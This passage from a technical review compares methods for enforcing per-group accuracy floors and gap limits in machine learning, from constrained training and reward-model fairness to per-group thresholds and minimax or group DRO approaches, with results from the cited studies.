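The method closest to training with a floor comes from Fontana, Naretto and Monreale, in *Optimizing and Tuning Fairness in Machine Learning*. They train a neural network under several fairness constraints and limit how much overall performance it may lose. Their method, FairLAB, uses an augmented Lagrangian. For a constraint c(θ) ≤ 0 with multiplier λ, it adds this term to the loss:

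(1/2σ) (max{0, λ + σc(θ)}² − λ²)

Here σ (sigma) is a positive constant. In the model step, the constraint's weight becomes max{0, λ + σc(θ)} instead of λ. With λ = 0.4 and σ = 10, a 1-point violation gives a weight of 0.5 and an 8-point violation gives 1.2. A large violation therefore has a stronger effect even before the next multiplier update.

The performance budget, β (beta), enters through two more constraints on an overall measure P, such as accuracy or F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall):

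P(θ) ≥ p* − β

P(θ) ≥ p* + s

Here p* is the best performance recorded so far in the run, and s is a small step. The first constraint limits how far performance can fall. The second pushes performance upwards throughout training, because p* rises whenever the model improves on it.

FairLAB calculates its measures from soft counts, so a person with a 70% predicted chance of the positive label adds 0.7 to the positive predictions and 0.3 to the negative ones. To keep the multipliers from growing too large, FairLAB updates them only when a violation has stopped improving for several passes through the data. It also limits how far predictions can shift for groups that already meet their constraints or nearly do. When there are many groups, it divides the constraints among several learners, which take turns updating the same model.

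The experiments used three datasets to predict income for 183,380 Californians (FolkTables), violent reoffending for 6,172 defendants in Florida (Compas) and high medical spending in 33,400 US records (MEPS). The baselines were an ordinary network, adversarial training, a method that combines several reweighted classifiers, and COSMOS, which approximates a frontier of models. The researchers limited the difference between groups to 0.20, in selection rates in some experiments and in equalised odds in others.

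When two attributes defined the groups, such as race and sex, FairLAB met the limit in all 18 tests with a budget of 0.05. The best competing method met it in six. Groups defined by three attributes were harder. The table gives F1, followed by the largest difference in selection rates.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FolkTables | 0.77, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.30 | 0.68, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.17 |
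| Compas | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.25 | 0.58, 0.19 |
| MEPS | 0.81, 0.59 | 0.76, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.17 | 0.71, 0.18 |

No competing method got below 0.33 on any of the three datasets. Even with the largest budget, FairLAB still had equalised odds differences of 0.28 on FolkTables and 0.24 on Compas.

The researchers also imposed seven constraints at once and compared FairLAB only with COSMOS. FairLAB usually came much closer to the limits, and on FolkTables it trained in 2.7 hours, compared with 4.5 days for COSMOS. But for equalised odds on MEPS, both methods met all seven constraints, with an F1 of 0.70 for FairLAB and 0.69 for COSMOS.

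Performance can fall below the ordinary network's by more than the budget. With seven equalised-odds constraints and a budget of 0.10, F1 on FolkTables fell to 0.60, which is 0.17 below the ordinary network's. This may be because p* is the best result within the run, which can be lower than the ordinary network's. It may also be because Fontana and colleagues keep the model with the highest combined score for performance and fairness, even if it exceeds the budget.

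Even a strict budget on overall performance would protect the reference group less than a floor does. In the running example, the baseline's overall accuracy is 90.4%, so a 5-point budget would allow model 4, at 86.4%, even though the larger group's accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Smaller groups could lose more accuracy within the same budget. A group that makes up 20% of the population could lose 25 points if the other groups stayed the same. A developer could in principle use the reference group's accuracy as P, which would turn the budget into a floor relative to the best result so far, but Fontana and colleagues did not test this.

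### Noisy estimates and unseen data

Each multiplier update depends on an estimate of group accuracy, and a batch may contain very few members of a small group. *Balancing Act* describes this problem in pruned networks, which keep only some of their connections. Its constraints limit each group's excess loss, which is the group's drop in accuracy minus the overall drop. As in the proxy-Lagrangian, the multiplier step uses true accuracies, while the model step uses differences in training loss.

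In one experiment, each of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset counted as a group. A batch held 128 images, or about 1.3 per group, so the researchers estimated each group's accuracy from the last 40 predictions for that group, which they kept in a replay buffer. This made the multipliers steadier. The constrained method added about 2% to the median training time.

The researchers also tried a single constraint on the difference between the most and least affected groups, which has the same form as the gap limit. It worked with five groups, but with 100 groups training never found a model that met the constraint. In both cases the multiplier kept growing. Their explanation is that only the two most extreme groups influence each model update. This is a good reason to give each group's gap its own multiplier.

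The researchers expect another failure when limits on excess gains narrow the acceptable range, though they did not test this. Noisy estimates would then usually fall outside the range, so the multipliers would keep increasing and never stabilise.

Together, a floor and a gap limit can leave only a narrow range of allowed accuracy for the reference group. Suppose the floor τ is 90%, the gap limit δ is 5 points, and no model exceeds 86% accuracy for the smaller group. The larger group, which is the reference group, must then have an accuracy between 90% and 91%. An estimate of 90% from 40 predictions has a standard error of 4.7 points, which is much wider than that range, and reducing the error to 1 point takes 900 predictions. If the multipliers for both constraints keep rising, the developer should first use more predictions for each estimate. If they still rise, there may be no model that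 satisfies both constraints.

Better estimates on the training data don't ensure that the constraints hold for new people. The table gives the largest excess loss for any group, in points, after ordinary fine-tuning and after constrained training.

| Dataset and groups | Connections removed | Tolerance | Ordinary: training → test | Constrained: training → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, by race | 99% | 2 | 2.3 → 2.1 | 1.8 → 2.0 |
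| UTKFace, by race and sex | 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 → 3.6 | 2.3 → 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, by class | 92.5% | 2 | 3.0 → 14.3 | 1.6 → 13.8 |

Constrained training met the tolerance on all three training sets, but on test data it did little better than ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the jump on CIFAR-100 is probably sampling noise, because the test set has only 100 images per class. However, the pruned network's overall accuracy also fell from 99.6% on the training set to about 65% on the test set.

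When a network labels nearly every training image correctly, the multipliers stay close to zero, even if the gap on new images is large. The developer can detect this by plotting the training and held-out gaps together, and may be able to fix it by calculating the accuracies for the multiplier step from examples that the model step never uses. The final check then needs a third set of data, because those held-out examples have influenced training.

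### Layers that guarantee a constraint

Training with a Lagrangian encourages a model to meet its constraints but does not guarantee that it will. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) instead add a final layer that replaces each batch of predictions with the closest batch that satisfies the constraints. The layer has usable gradients almost everywhere, so the rest of the network can be trained with it in place.

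The guarantee covers linear constraints on the model's scores, such as a limit on the difference between two groups' average scores. Suppose two equally large groups have average scores of 0.70 and 0.50, and the limit is 0.10. The closest solution lowers every score in the first group by 0.05 and raises every score in the second by 0.05. If a high score is a benefit, this is levelling down. A minimum of 0.70 for the first group's average is also a linear constraint. Adding it would leave the first group's scores unchanged and raise every score in the second by 0.10.

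When predictions arrive in small batches, enforcing the limit on each batch would be too restrictive. The method instead uses a multiplier that rises after batches where the difference is too large and falls after the others. As the number of batches grows, the average difference across batches, weighted by batch size, falls to or below the limit.

They compared the layer with adjusting an ordinary network's predictions after training and with adding a penalty to the loss. On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiles, the layer's accuracy with one network design was 91.8%, against 88.8% for later adjustment and 50.1% for the penalty. On FairFace, where the task was to tell whether someone was over 30, the figures were 80.8%, 76.5% and 55.1%. The layer was also the most accurate across four other network designs.

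The penalty results are weak evidence about penalties in general. The permitted differences were tiny (0.001 and 0.0001 on the scale of the model's raw scores), so the researchers chose very large penalty weights to meet them. The resulting models satisfied the constraints but were barely more accurate than chance. The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic datasets, depending on the batch sizes. It did worse than the other methods on six to eight datasets where the constraints were tight.

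The layer can't guarantee a minimum accuracy or a limit on the accuracy gap. Calculating accuracy requires the true labels, which aren't available when the model makes a new prediction. Even in training, accuracy depends on which side of the cut-off each score falls, so constraints on it are not linear in the scores. Troxell and colleagues leave non-convex constraints to future work.

### Reward models for language models

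Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores possible responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness constraints to the reward model's training. Its method, FARO, uses a Lagrangian with multipliers for differences between demographic groups.

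One version limits the difference between groups in the average probability that the reward model gives to the preferred response. This constraint is called demographic parity, but because the preferred response is always the correct answer here, it is in effect a soft limit on the accuracy gap. It sets no minimum accuracy, so a reward model that gave every response a 50% chance would satisfy it.

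The soft version can also differ sharply from true accuracy. It isn't generally an upper bound on the true violation, although Choi and colleagues describe it as one. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a probability of 51% in every pair from one group and 49% in every pair from another. The soft gap is 2 points, but the true accuracy gap is 100 points, because the model ranks every pair correctly for the first group and incorrectly for the second.

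FARO compares every other group with one reference group to keep the number of constraints manageable. With 20 groups, it makes 19 comparisons instead of 190. Using a single reference group weakens the guarantee, because two groups that are each within 5 points of it can be 10 points apart. The paper's bound on the remaining violation includes a term that shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size.

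The researchers tested three small language models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't contain the answer. For Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), the demographic-parity version reduced the bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy on them fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. It also reduced the bias score from 11.91 to 9.15 for Phi-3 Mini and from 11.44 to 9.11 for Qwen 2.5. Accuracy rose slightly for Qwen and by more than 4 points for Phi.

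These comparisons are with the original language models, not with an unconstrained reward model trained on the same preferences, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the constraints. A test on US census data is more direct because it includes an unconstrained classifier. The same version reduced the difference in positive rates from 3.7 points to 0.7, and its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for the unconstrained classifier.

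## Enforcing the constraints after training

A developer who can't change the training method can still enforce a floor and a gap limit. They can train many models and choose one that satisfies both constraints, or keep a single model and change the score each group needs for the positive label.

### Choosing among trained models

Models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate but make their errors on different people. So a developer can train many models with different settings, measure each group's accuracy on held-out data, discard every model whose accuracy for the best group is below the minimum, and keep the one with the smallest gap between the best and worst groups.

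Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, tested an early version of this idea, with a baseline network's overall accuracy as the minimum. For each of four datasets, they trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different layer sizes, learning rates and other settings, and took the most accurate as the baseline. They then trained 960 networks with each of two fairness methods, combining the same 96 settings with 10 strengths of the fairness term. One method penalised differences between groups in the predicted probabilities, and the other trained a second network to guess people's groups from the predictions. From each set of 960, they chose the fairest network that was at least as accurate as the baseline on held-out data.

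The table compares the baseline with the network chosen for the second method, using separate test data. The gaps are in selection rates, not accuracy.

| Dataset | Prediction | Accuracy (%) | Selection-rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 68.8 → 69.4 | By race: 14.5 → 2.6 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 85.4 → 85.6 | By sex: 18.4 → 14.9 |
| Bank | Subscribing to a deposit | 89.7 → 89.7 | By job: 1.7 → 1.1 |
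| Heritage Health | Raised mortality risk | 86.0 → 86.4 | By age: 39.7 → 38.9 |

The improvement was large for race on COMPAS but slight for age on the health data. The paper says both methods improved every fairness measure, but its results include exceptions. On Adult, for example, the penalty method widened the selection-rate gap by nationality from 6.0 to 6.5 points.

Islam and colleagues give two reasons why a network can become fairer without losing accuracy. A fairness term can reduce overfitting, and errors can move from one group to another while their total stays the same. The size of the search may also have helped, because each fairness method had ten times as many chances as the baseline to produce an accurate network. A smaller search, which kept the baseline's settings and varied only the strength of the fairness term, found no network on Adult or Bank that was fairer than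 the baseline and at least as accurate.

For accuracy gaps, this floor prevents all the groups' accuracies from falling at once, but it is often too strict. In the five-model example, only the baseline reaches 90.4% overall accuracy, so its 13-point gap would remain.

### Keeping 95% of the baseline's accuracy

A looser rule allows a small loss of accuracy. Islam and colleagues describe an earlier study that minimised unfairness while letting accuracy fall by at most 5% from the baseline. In the five-model example, a 5% fall from the baseline's 90.4% gives a minimum of 85.9%, which models 1 to 4 all reach. The rule selects model 4, which has the smallest gap of the four, with 87% accuracy for the larger group and 84% for the smaller one. Model 3 is more accurate for both groups, at 91% and 86%, but the rule excludes it because its gap is 5 points instead of 3.

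The rule is looser than it sounds because it allows the error rate in the example to rise from 9.6% to 14.1%, which is almost 50% more errors. If the baseline were 99% accurate, the error rate could rise from 1% to nearly 6%. The rule can even accept a useless model. In the bank marketing experiment from the previous section, a model that predicted no subscribers was 88.6% accurate. If the baseline were 89.7% accurate, like the one in the table, the cut-off would be 85.2%, so that model would pass and would be chosen because its selection-rate gap is zero.

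Applying the 95% to the larger group's accuracy gives a floor of 88.4% and selects model 3. But if the list also included a model with accuracies of 89% and 85%, the rule would select that model for its smaller, 4-point gap, although model 3 is better for both groups. It is safer to set a gap limit and then choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. With a 5-point limit, this selects model 3 from either list, even with the original 85.9% cut-off. The developer should then test the chosen model on new data, because the best result among hundreds of models is partly luck.

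### A separate cut-off for each group

Most classifiers give each person a score between 0 and 1 and assign the positive label if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. A developer can instead set a separate threshold for each group. This leaves the scores unchanged, so it also works with a model bought from another company.

To find the cut-offs, a program tries many combinations on held-out data and keeps the best one that satisfies the constraints. The toolkit *OxonFair* speeds this up by sorting each group's members by score. Lowering the cut-off past one person changes only that person's label, so a running count gives the group's confusion matrix at every cut-off. The program still has to compare combinations across groups. With 100 cut-offs per group, there are 10,000 combinations for two groups and 10 billion for five. On the Adult data, the search took 0.04 seconds with two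 groups, 0.79 seconds with four and 43 seconds with five.

Separate cut-offs are much less useful for accuracy gaps than for gaps in selection rates or recall. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a cut-off of 0.5 gives everyone their more likely label. Each group then has the highest accuracy the scores allow, and moving its cut-off can only lower that accuracy. In the screening example, where accuracy is 94% for group A and 86% for group B, separate cut-offs could reduce the gap from 8 points to 5 only by lowering group A's accuracy to 91%, which a floor of 92% would not allow.

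Separate cut-offs can help when the scores are wrong for one group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in group B have scores between 0.4 and 0.5, but 30 of them are ill. Lowering the group's cut-off to 0.4 corrects 30 labels and makes 20 wrong, which raises accuracy from 86% to 87%. If only 20 of the 50 were ill, the same change would lower accuracy to 85%. A developer should therefore check whether the worst group's scores match how often its members have the disease before searching for cut-offs.

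### Setting a floor in OxonFair

OxonFair's main command has the form `fit(objective, constraint, value)`. Its built-in measures include the highest group accuracy, the lowest and the largest difference between groups, so a developer can write a floor directly:

- `fit(accuracy.max_diff, accuracy.max, 0.92)` finds the smallest gap with a 92% floor for the best group.
- `fit(accuracy.min, accuracy.max, 0.92)` finds the highest worst-group accuracy with the same floor.

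The search checks each combination separately, so it works even though a best-group floor makes the problem non-convex. But the command takes only one constraint, so the developer has to compare the resulting gap with the gap limit. The developer should also check the floor, because if no combination meets it, OxonFair returns the one that comes closest. With three or more groups, `accuracy.diff` is the wrong measure for a gap limit, since it averages the differences between groups.

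*OxonFair* also shows why the search needs held-out data. With default settings, a decision tree labelled every training example in the Adult data correctly, so a method that enforced equal recall during training had no gap to correct. On test data, the recall gap was 8.8 points. Choosing cut-offs on held-out data reduced it to 1.1 points, while accuracy stayed at 81%.

One experiment limited the accuracy gap itself, using three racial groups in the COMPAS data. The average gap fell from 1.3 to 0.6 points and overall accuracy rose from 66.1% to 66.6%. This is weak evidence because the original gap was small and one group had only 350 people in the test data.

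The search can also maximise the lowest accuracy of any group. With groups defined by sex and true label, this raised the lowest accuracy from 64.1% to 85.8% on average across 14 CelebA labels, while overall accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.9%. Much of this improvement probably came from trading one kind of error for another. An ordinary model often misses positive cases when they are rare, and a lower cut-off catches more of them but also causes more false alarms.

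### Choosing between models at random

As the previous section showed, randomly choosing which of two models makes each prediction can give a smaller accuracy gap than any single model that meets the floor. If the floor for the larger group is 91.5%, the best single model is model 2, with a gap of 9 points. Using model 1 for a random quarter of predictions and model 3 for the rest gives 91.5% accuracy for the larger group and 84.5% for the smaller, a gap of 7 points.

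If the system has access to each person's group, it can do better without randomness. Using model 1 for the larger group and model 3 for the smaller one gives accuracies of 93% and 86%, the highest for each group among the five models. But the gap is still 7 points, and with these models the only way to narrow it is to lower the larger group's accuracy.

A developer can also randomise between two cut-offs for the same model. Each cut-off gives a group a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and mixing cut-offs can produce any pair of rates in between. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose each group's pair of rates, minimising the loss from errors while keeping the differences between groups within a set limit.

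They designed it for equalised odds, but it could also handle accuracy. If a share π of a group is ill, the group's accuracy is

π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate).

This is linear in the two rates, so a developer could add a gap limit and a floor for a named reference group.

Randomising is most useful when the limit is very strict. In an example from the paper, making the error rates exactly equal required some random predictions, but allowing a 5-point difference did not.

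### Which cut-offs are optimal

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves what form the best decision rules take when a decision maker, such as a bank, weighs its own return against fairness between groups. It measures fairness by comparing the groups' average benefit from the decisions. Earlier theorems mostly covered exact equality, but the paper's theorem also covers partial fairness, where some difference in average benefit remains.

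The best rules use a fixed cut-off for each group, applied to each person's true probability of the positive outcome. Wilms and Heitz prove this by showing that if a group's rule isn't a cut-off, they can raise the decision maker's return without changing the group's average benefit, by making positive decisions more likely at one probability and less likely at another. Their theorem covers only one fairness measure at a time. But because this step keeps each group's average benefit constant, the argument still works when a floor and a gap limit both apply to that benefit.

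The best rule sometimes gives positive decisions only to people below the cut-off. In one simulated example, a positive decision helped people with the positive outcome and harmed everyone else. When the difference in average benefit between the groups had to be below 0.18, the best rule for one group chose the people who were least likely to benefit, which levelled that group down.

If a group's benefit is its accuracy, the formulas in the paper imply that such a rule is optimal only when the group's accuracy has to be lower than it would be if everyone in the group got the same label. A floor and a gap limit prevent this if τ − δ is above that level. If the decision maker's goal is also overall accuracy, the theorem gives no reason to prefer cut-offs, because any two rules with the same group accuracies have the same overall accuracy, even if one of them is random.

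The theorem assumes that the true probabilities are known, so Wilms and Heitz also tried estimated ones. On the Adult data, separate cut-offs for men and women gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than an algorithm that balanced the two during training. They chose the cut-offs on the same test data they used for the comparison. This favours their method, but probably only slightly, because the test data covered 40,222 people and they chose only two cut-offs.

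### Comparisons with other fairness methods

The largest comparison of separate cut-offs with other methods is by Cruz and Hardt. They trained 1,000 models on each of five US census datasets, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model and fairness method. Further tests with two racial groups and with other data brought the total to 11,000 models. They defined fairness as equalised odds, mostly between four racial groups.

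"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that many earlier comparisons were misleading. Some compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look fairer only because its model was better. Others required exact equality from the method that sets a separate cut-off for each group, but only approximate equality from the method they compared it with.

To avoid both problems, they first removed the fairness constraint from every model by choosing new cut-offs for accuracy alone, a step they call unprocessing. They then took the most accurate of the resulting models and adjusted its cut-offs to meet each possible limit on the difference in error rates. On every dataset, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 original models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

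However, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method on three of the five main datasets and was an ordinary model on the other two. The result also may not apply to images or text, which were not tested, and it doesn't extend to accuracy gaps. If a model's scores are already accurate, new cut-offs can narrow those gaps only by making the best group worse off.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) say in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that adjusting a finished model often reduces accuracy more than enforcing fairness during training does, but they value being able to change the fairness limit without retraining.

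Their method for two groups shows how this works for selection rates. If the groups make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the population, the cut-offs are

group 0: 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

group 1: 1/2 + t/(2p₁)

As t increases, group 0's selection rate never falls and group 1's never rises. A program can therefore find the smallest adjustment that meets the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With an 80% to 20% split and t = 0.04, the cut-off rises to 0.525 for the larger group and falls to 0.40 for the smaller one.

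To reduce the loss of accuracy, Sakata and Fukuchi also train the model so that more people are close to the cut-off of the fairest classifier. In their experiments, this gave better trade-offs than cut-offs alone and was competitive with methods that retrain for each limit. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cruz and Hardt, who point out that separate cut-offs are close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible. That is probably easier to achieve on large census datasets than elsewhere.

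### When separate cut-offs widen the gap

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer chooses separate cut-offs for each group and sometimes randomises between them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested it in eight evaluations covering areas such as criminal justice, lending, health and education. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data. Each evaluation included up to three kinds of model, giving 21 cases.

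When ThresholdOptimizer was set to equalise selection rates, the gap on test data narrowed in 12 cases and widened in nine. It narrowed in nine of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 20 points, and widened in three of the four where the original gap was below 5 points.

The table lists the nine cases where the gap widened. For six of them, Narla repeated the measurement with one change, either leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data or choosing the cut-offs on data the model had not trained on.

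| Data and model | Original result (points) | Change | New result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | Small groups left out | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | Small groups left out | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | Small groups left out | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | Small groups left out | 30.2 → 7.8 |
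| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | Held-out cut-offs | 23.5 → 0.7 |
| Medical use, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | Held-out cut-offs | 8.6 → 3.7 |
| Consumer loans, logistic regression | 1.8 → 1.9 | – | – |
| Farm loans, logistic regression | 0.5 → 1.6 | – | – |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 → 3.1 | – | – |

The six largest failures therefore seem to come from how Narla chose the cut-offs or measured the gap. The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant, so that group's selection rate had to be either 0% or 100%. The random forests fitted their training data almost perfectly, so cut-offs chosen on the same data worked poorly for new people. But for the other two kinds of model on the student and medical data, cut-offs chosen on held-out data narrowed the gap less than the original cut-offs did.

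The loan cases show the risk of correcting a gap that is already small. Unlike exact equality, a gap limit avoids this risk. With a limit of 5 points, all four loan models would have passed without adjustment.

A smaller gap didn't always mean better predictions. The gradient boosting model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. ThresholdOptimizer made the rates almost equal by raising the share of predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter. Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted, so at least half of those it flagged had repaid their loans.

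Accuracy also fell sharply in some cases. On the law school data, gradient boosting lost 15.9 points from a baseline of 91.0%, while a random forest reduced the gap by a similar amount and lost 1.0 point. Even a floor at 95% of the baseline's accuracy would have ruled out the gradient boosting result. Part of the loss came from a change of goal, because ThresholdOptimizer was set to weight positive and negative cases equally, while the baseline used the ordinary cut-off.

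### Using group membership in decisions

To apply separate cut-offs, the system needs each person's group when it makes a prediction. Many organisations don't collect this information. *OxonFair* can use a second classifier to predict the group, with a separate cut-off for people whose group is uncertain. Some people will get the wrong group's cut-off, and the developer still needs the true groups in the held-out data to check the result. Choosing among finished models requires group membership only for testing, and everyone gets the same model and cut-off.

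Treating groups differently may also be illegal. Two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. OxonFair calls this a form of positive discrimination and warns that it will often be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests.

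Removing group membership from the inputs may not settle the legal question. In the experiment on the Adult data, Wilms and Heitz examined a trained algorithm that had no access to people's sex but still learned something close to separate cut-offs for men and women from other information. They ask whether the law should treat such a model differently from one with explicit group cut-offs. In the United States, choosing a finished model for its smaller racial gap also carries legal risk, given the Justice Department's 2026 opinion.

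## Methods that trade fairness against accuracy without a floor

Many fairness methods set no minimum for any group. They give the developer a single score to maximise, and the group accuracies are whatever the best-scoring model produces. The simplest is a weighted penalty:

overall accuracy − μ × gap

Here μ is the weight on the gap, or the number of points of overall accuracy the developer would give up to narrow the gap by one point. Earlier, μ was the multiplier on the accuracy floor.

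With two groups, let p be the best group's share of the population, and let A_b and A_w be the accuracies of the best and worst groups. Overall accuracy is pA_b + (1 − p)A_w and the gap is A_b − A_w, so the score equals

(p − μ)A_b + (1 − p + μ)A_w.

Raising μ moves weight from the best group to the worst. Once μ exceeds p, the best group's weight is negative, so the score rises when the model gets worse for that group and nothing else changes.

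Model 3 from the running example is 91% accurate for the larger group (80% of people) and 86% accurate for the smaller one. With μ = 1, its score is 90 − 5 = 85. If the developer reverses correct predictions in the larger group until its accuracy is also 86%, the score rises to 86, although accuracy has not improved for either group. With μ = 0.5, the same change lowers the score from 87.5 to 86.

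The safe range for μ shrinks as the best group gets smaller. With ten groups of equal size, any μ above 0.1 gives the best group a negative weight.

If the developer can only choose among the five finished models, levelling down starts later, because none of them lowers only the larger group's accuracy.

| μ | Weight on the larger group | Winning model | Larger and smaller group's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
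| Below 0.05 | Above 0.75 | 1 | 93, 80 |
| 0.05 to 1.8 | 0.75 to −1 | 3 | 91, 86 |
| 1.8 to 3.3 | −1 to −2.5 | 4 | 87, 84 |
| Above 3.3 | Below −2.5 | 5 | 80, 79 |

Model 2, with group accuracies of 92% and 83%, ties for best with models 1 and 3 when μ is exactly 0.05 and loses at every other weight. A gap limit of 9 points selects it alone, because it has the highest overall accuracy of the four models that pass.

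### What a weight can't specify

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain why a fixed weight can miss a result that a constraint reaches. Minimising a weighted sum cannot find points where the trade-off curve bends inwards. Their example minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, with x between 0° and 90°. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°, where cos x is 0.87. But the weighted sum cos x + c sin x is always lowest at one end of the range. A weight c below 1 gives 90°, where sin x is twice the limit, and a weight above 1 gives 0°, where cos x is higher than it needs to be.

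A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training, found the right answer at every limit tested. It needed an update rule that damped the swings in the weight.

Weights also take longer to tune. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can find a solution in one. They also object that weights hide decisions, because lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, while raising a gap limit from 5 points to 8 is a visible change that others can question. They accept penalties for soft preferences, so their argument applies only where the gap limit is a requirement.

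### Minimax fairness

Minimax fairness minimises the largest group error and never gives a group a negative weight. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) first restrict the choice to a frontier of models where no group's error can be reduced without increasing another's. From these they choose the model with the lowest error for its worst group, which is model 3. Their frontier doesn't account for the gap between groups, so it excludes models 4 and 5, which are on the frontier that Liang and colleagues use.

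They show that any set of positive group weights leads to a model on this frontier. A penalty with μ below p only reweights the groups, so it also leads to a model on the frontier. The converse, that each model on the frontier can be reached with some set of weights, holds only if the problem is convex. Martinez and colleagues argue that deep networks meet this condition, referring to a network flexible enough to represent any function. Ramirez and colleagues say that deep learning rarely meets it, but they are referring to training the parameters of a particular network.

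The theory also shows how the weights affect individual predictions. For two common loss functions, the best score for a person is a weighted average of each group's true probability for people with the same features. Suppose certain features are equally common in both groups, but 70% of the people with them are ill in group A and 30% in group B. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the score is 0.62, so the model labels all of them ill and is right for 70% in A and 30% in B. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.46, so the label changes to healthy and the accuracies swap. This conflict disappears if people with the same features are equally likely to be ill in both groups, or if the features reveal which group a person belongs to.

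With two groups, the model on the frontier with the smallest gap is also the minimax model. With three groups, these can be different models. Suppose one model has accuracies of 94%, 88% and 82%, and another has 90%, 90% and 80%. The second has a smaller gap (10 points instead of 12) and is more accurate for the middle group, so both can be on the frontier. But the second is less accurate for the best and worst groups, and the first is the minimax model.

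If a law requires equal accuracy, Martinez and colleagues suggest starting with the minimax model and making it less accurate for the better-served groups. Doing this to model 3 gives 86% for both groups. Pereira and colleagues credit Martinez and colleagues with a proof that no other available model with equal accuracies does better. Comparing the result with model 3 shows how much accuracy the larger group loses because of the law.

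### Two minimax algorithms

Diana and colleagues find minimax models through a game between a regulator, who sets the weights on the groups, and a learner, who trains a model for those weights:

1. Start with each group's weight equal to its share of the population.
2. Train the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its error), where η is a step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then choose at random among all the trained models for each prediction.

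In the running example with η = 5, the learner starts with model 1, whose errors are 7% and 20%. The smaller group's share of the total weight then rises from 20% to 32%. Model 3 is better than model 1 once this share passes 25%, so the learner switches to it in the second round and keeps it.

With K groups, the worst-group error is within ε of the lowest possible after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. For two groups and an ε of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. No efficient method can guarantee this for classification errors, so the researchers used heuristics in their classification experiments.

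Their other algorithm minimises overall error while keeping every group's error at or below a cap γ, which sets a minimum accuracy for every group. Each group's weight is p_k + λ_k, where p_k is its share of the population and λ_k is the multiplier on its cap. Because multipliers are never negative, no group's weight can fall below its population share, so this method never rewards lower accuracy for the best group. With a cap of 17%, it can also reach model 2's accuracies of 92% and 83%.

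The guarantee for this algorithm is much weaker. For two groups and a one-point margin, the formula gives about 250 billion rounds, so in practice the developer has to measure whether the caps hold. Neither algorithm limits the gap between the best and worst groups. If one group is much harder to predict, the minimax model can be far less accurate for that group than for the others.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

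Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) starts from a different problem, which is that the mix of groups may change after training. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example, in which doctors may start ordering different combinations of tests. Group DRO minimises the average loss under the worst possible mix:

min over f of max over λ of Σ_g λ_g L_g(f)

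Here L_g is the average loss for group g, and the λ_g are the groups' shares of the mix, which add up to 1. A weighted average of the losses can't exceed the largest loss, so the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore has the same objective as minimax fairness.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO and constraints on training accuracy both fail when a large neural network fits its training data perfectly. They strengthened regularisation by increasing the penalty on the network's weights or ending training earlier. This raised accuracy for the worst group by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

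The group with the highest loss isn't always the one the model serves worst. Among the hospital patients in the comparison below, 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that assigned every patient the death rate of their age group would have an average log loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Group DRO would concentrate on the older patients, even though the model couldn't distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones in either group.

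### The comparison on health records

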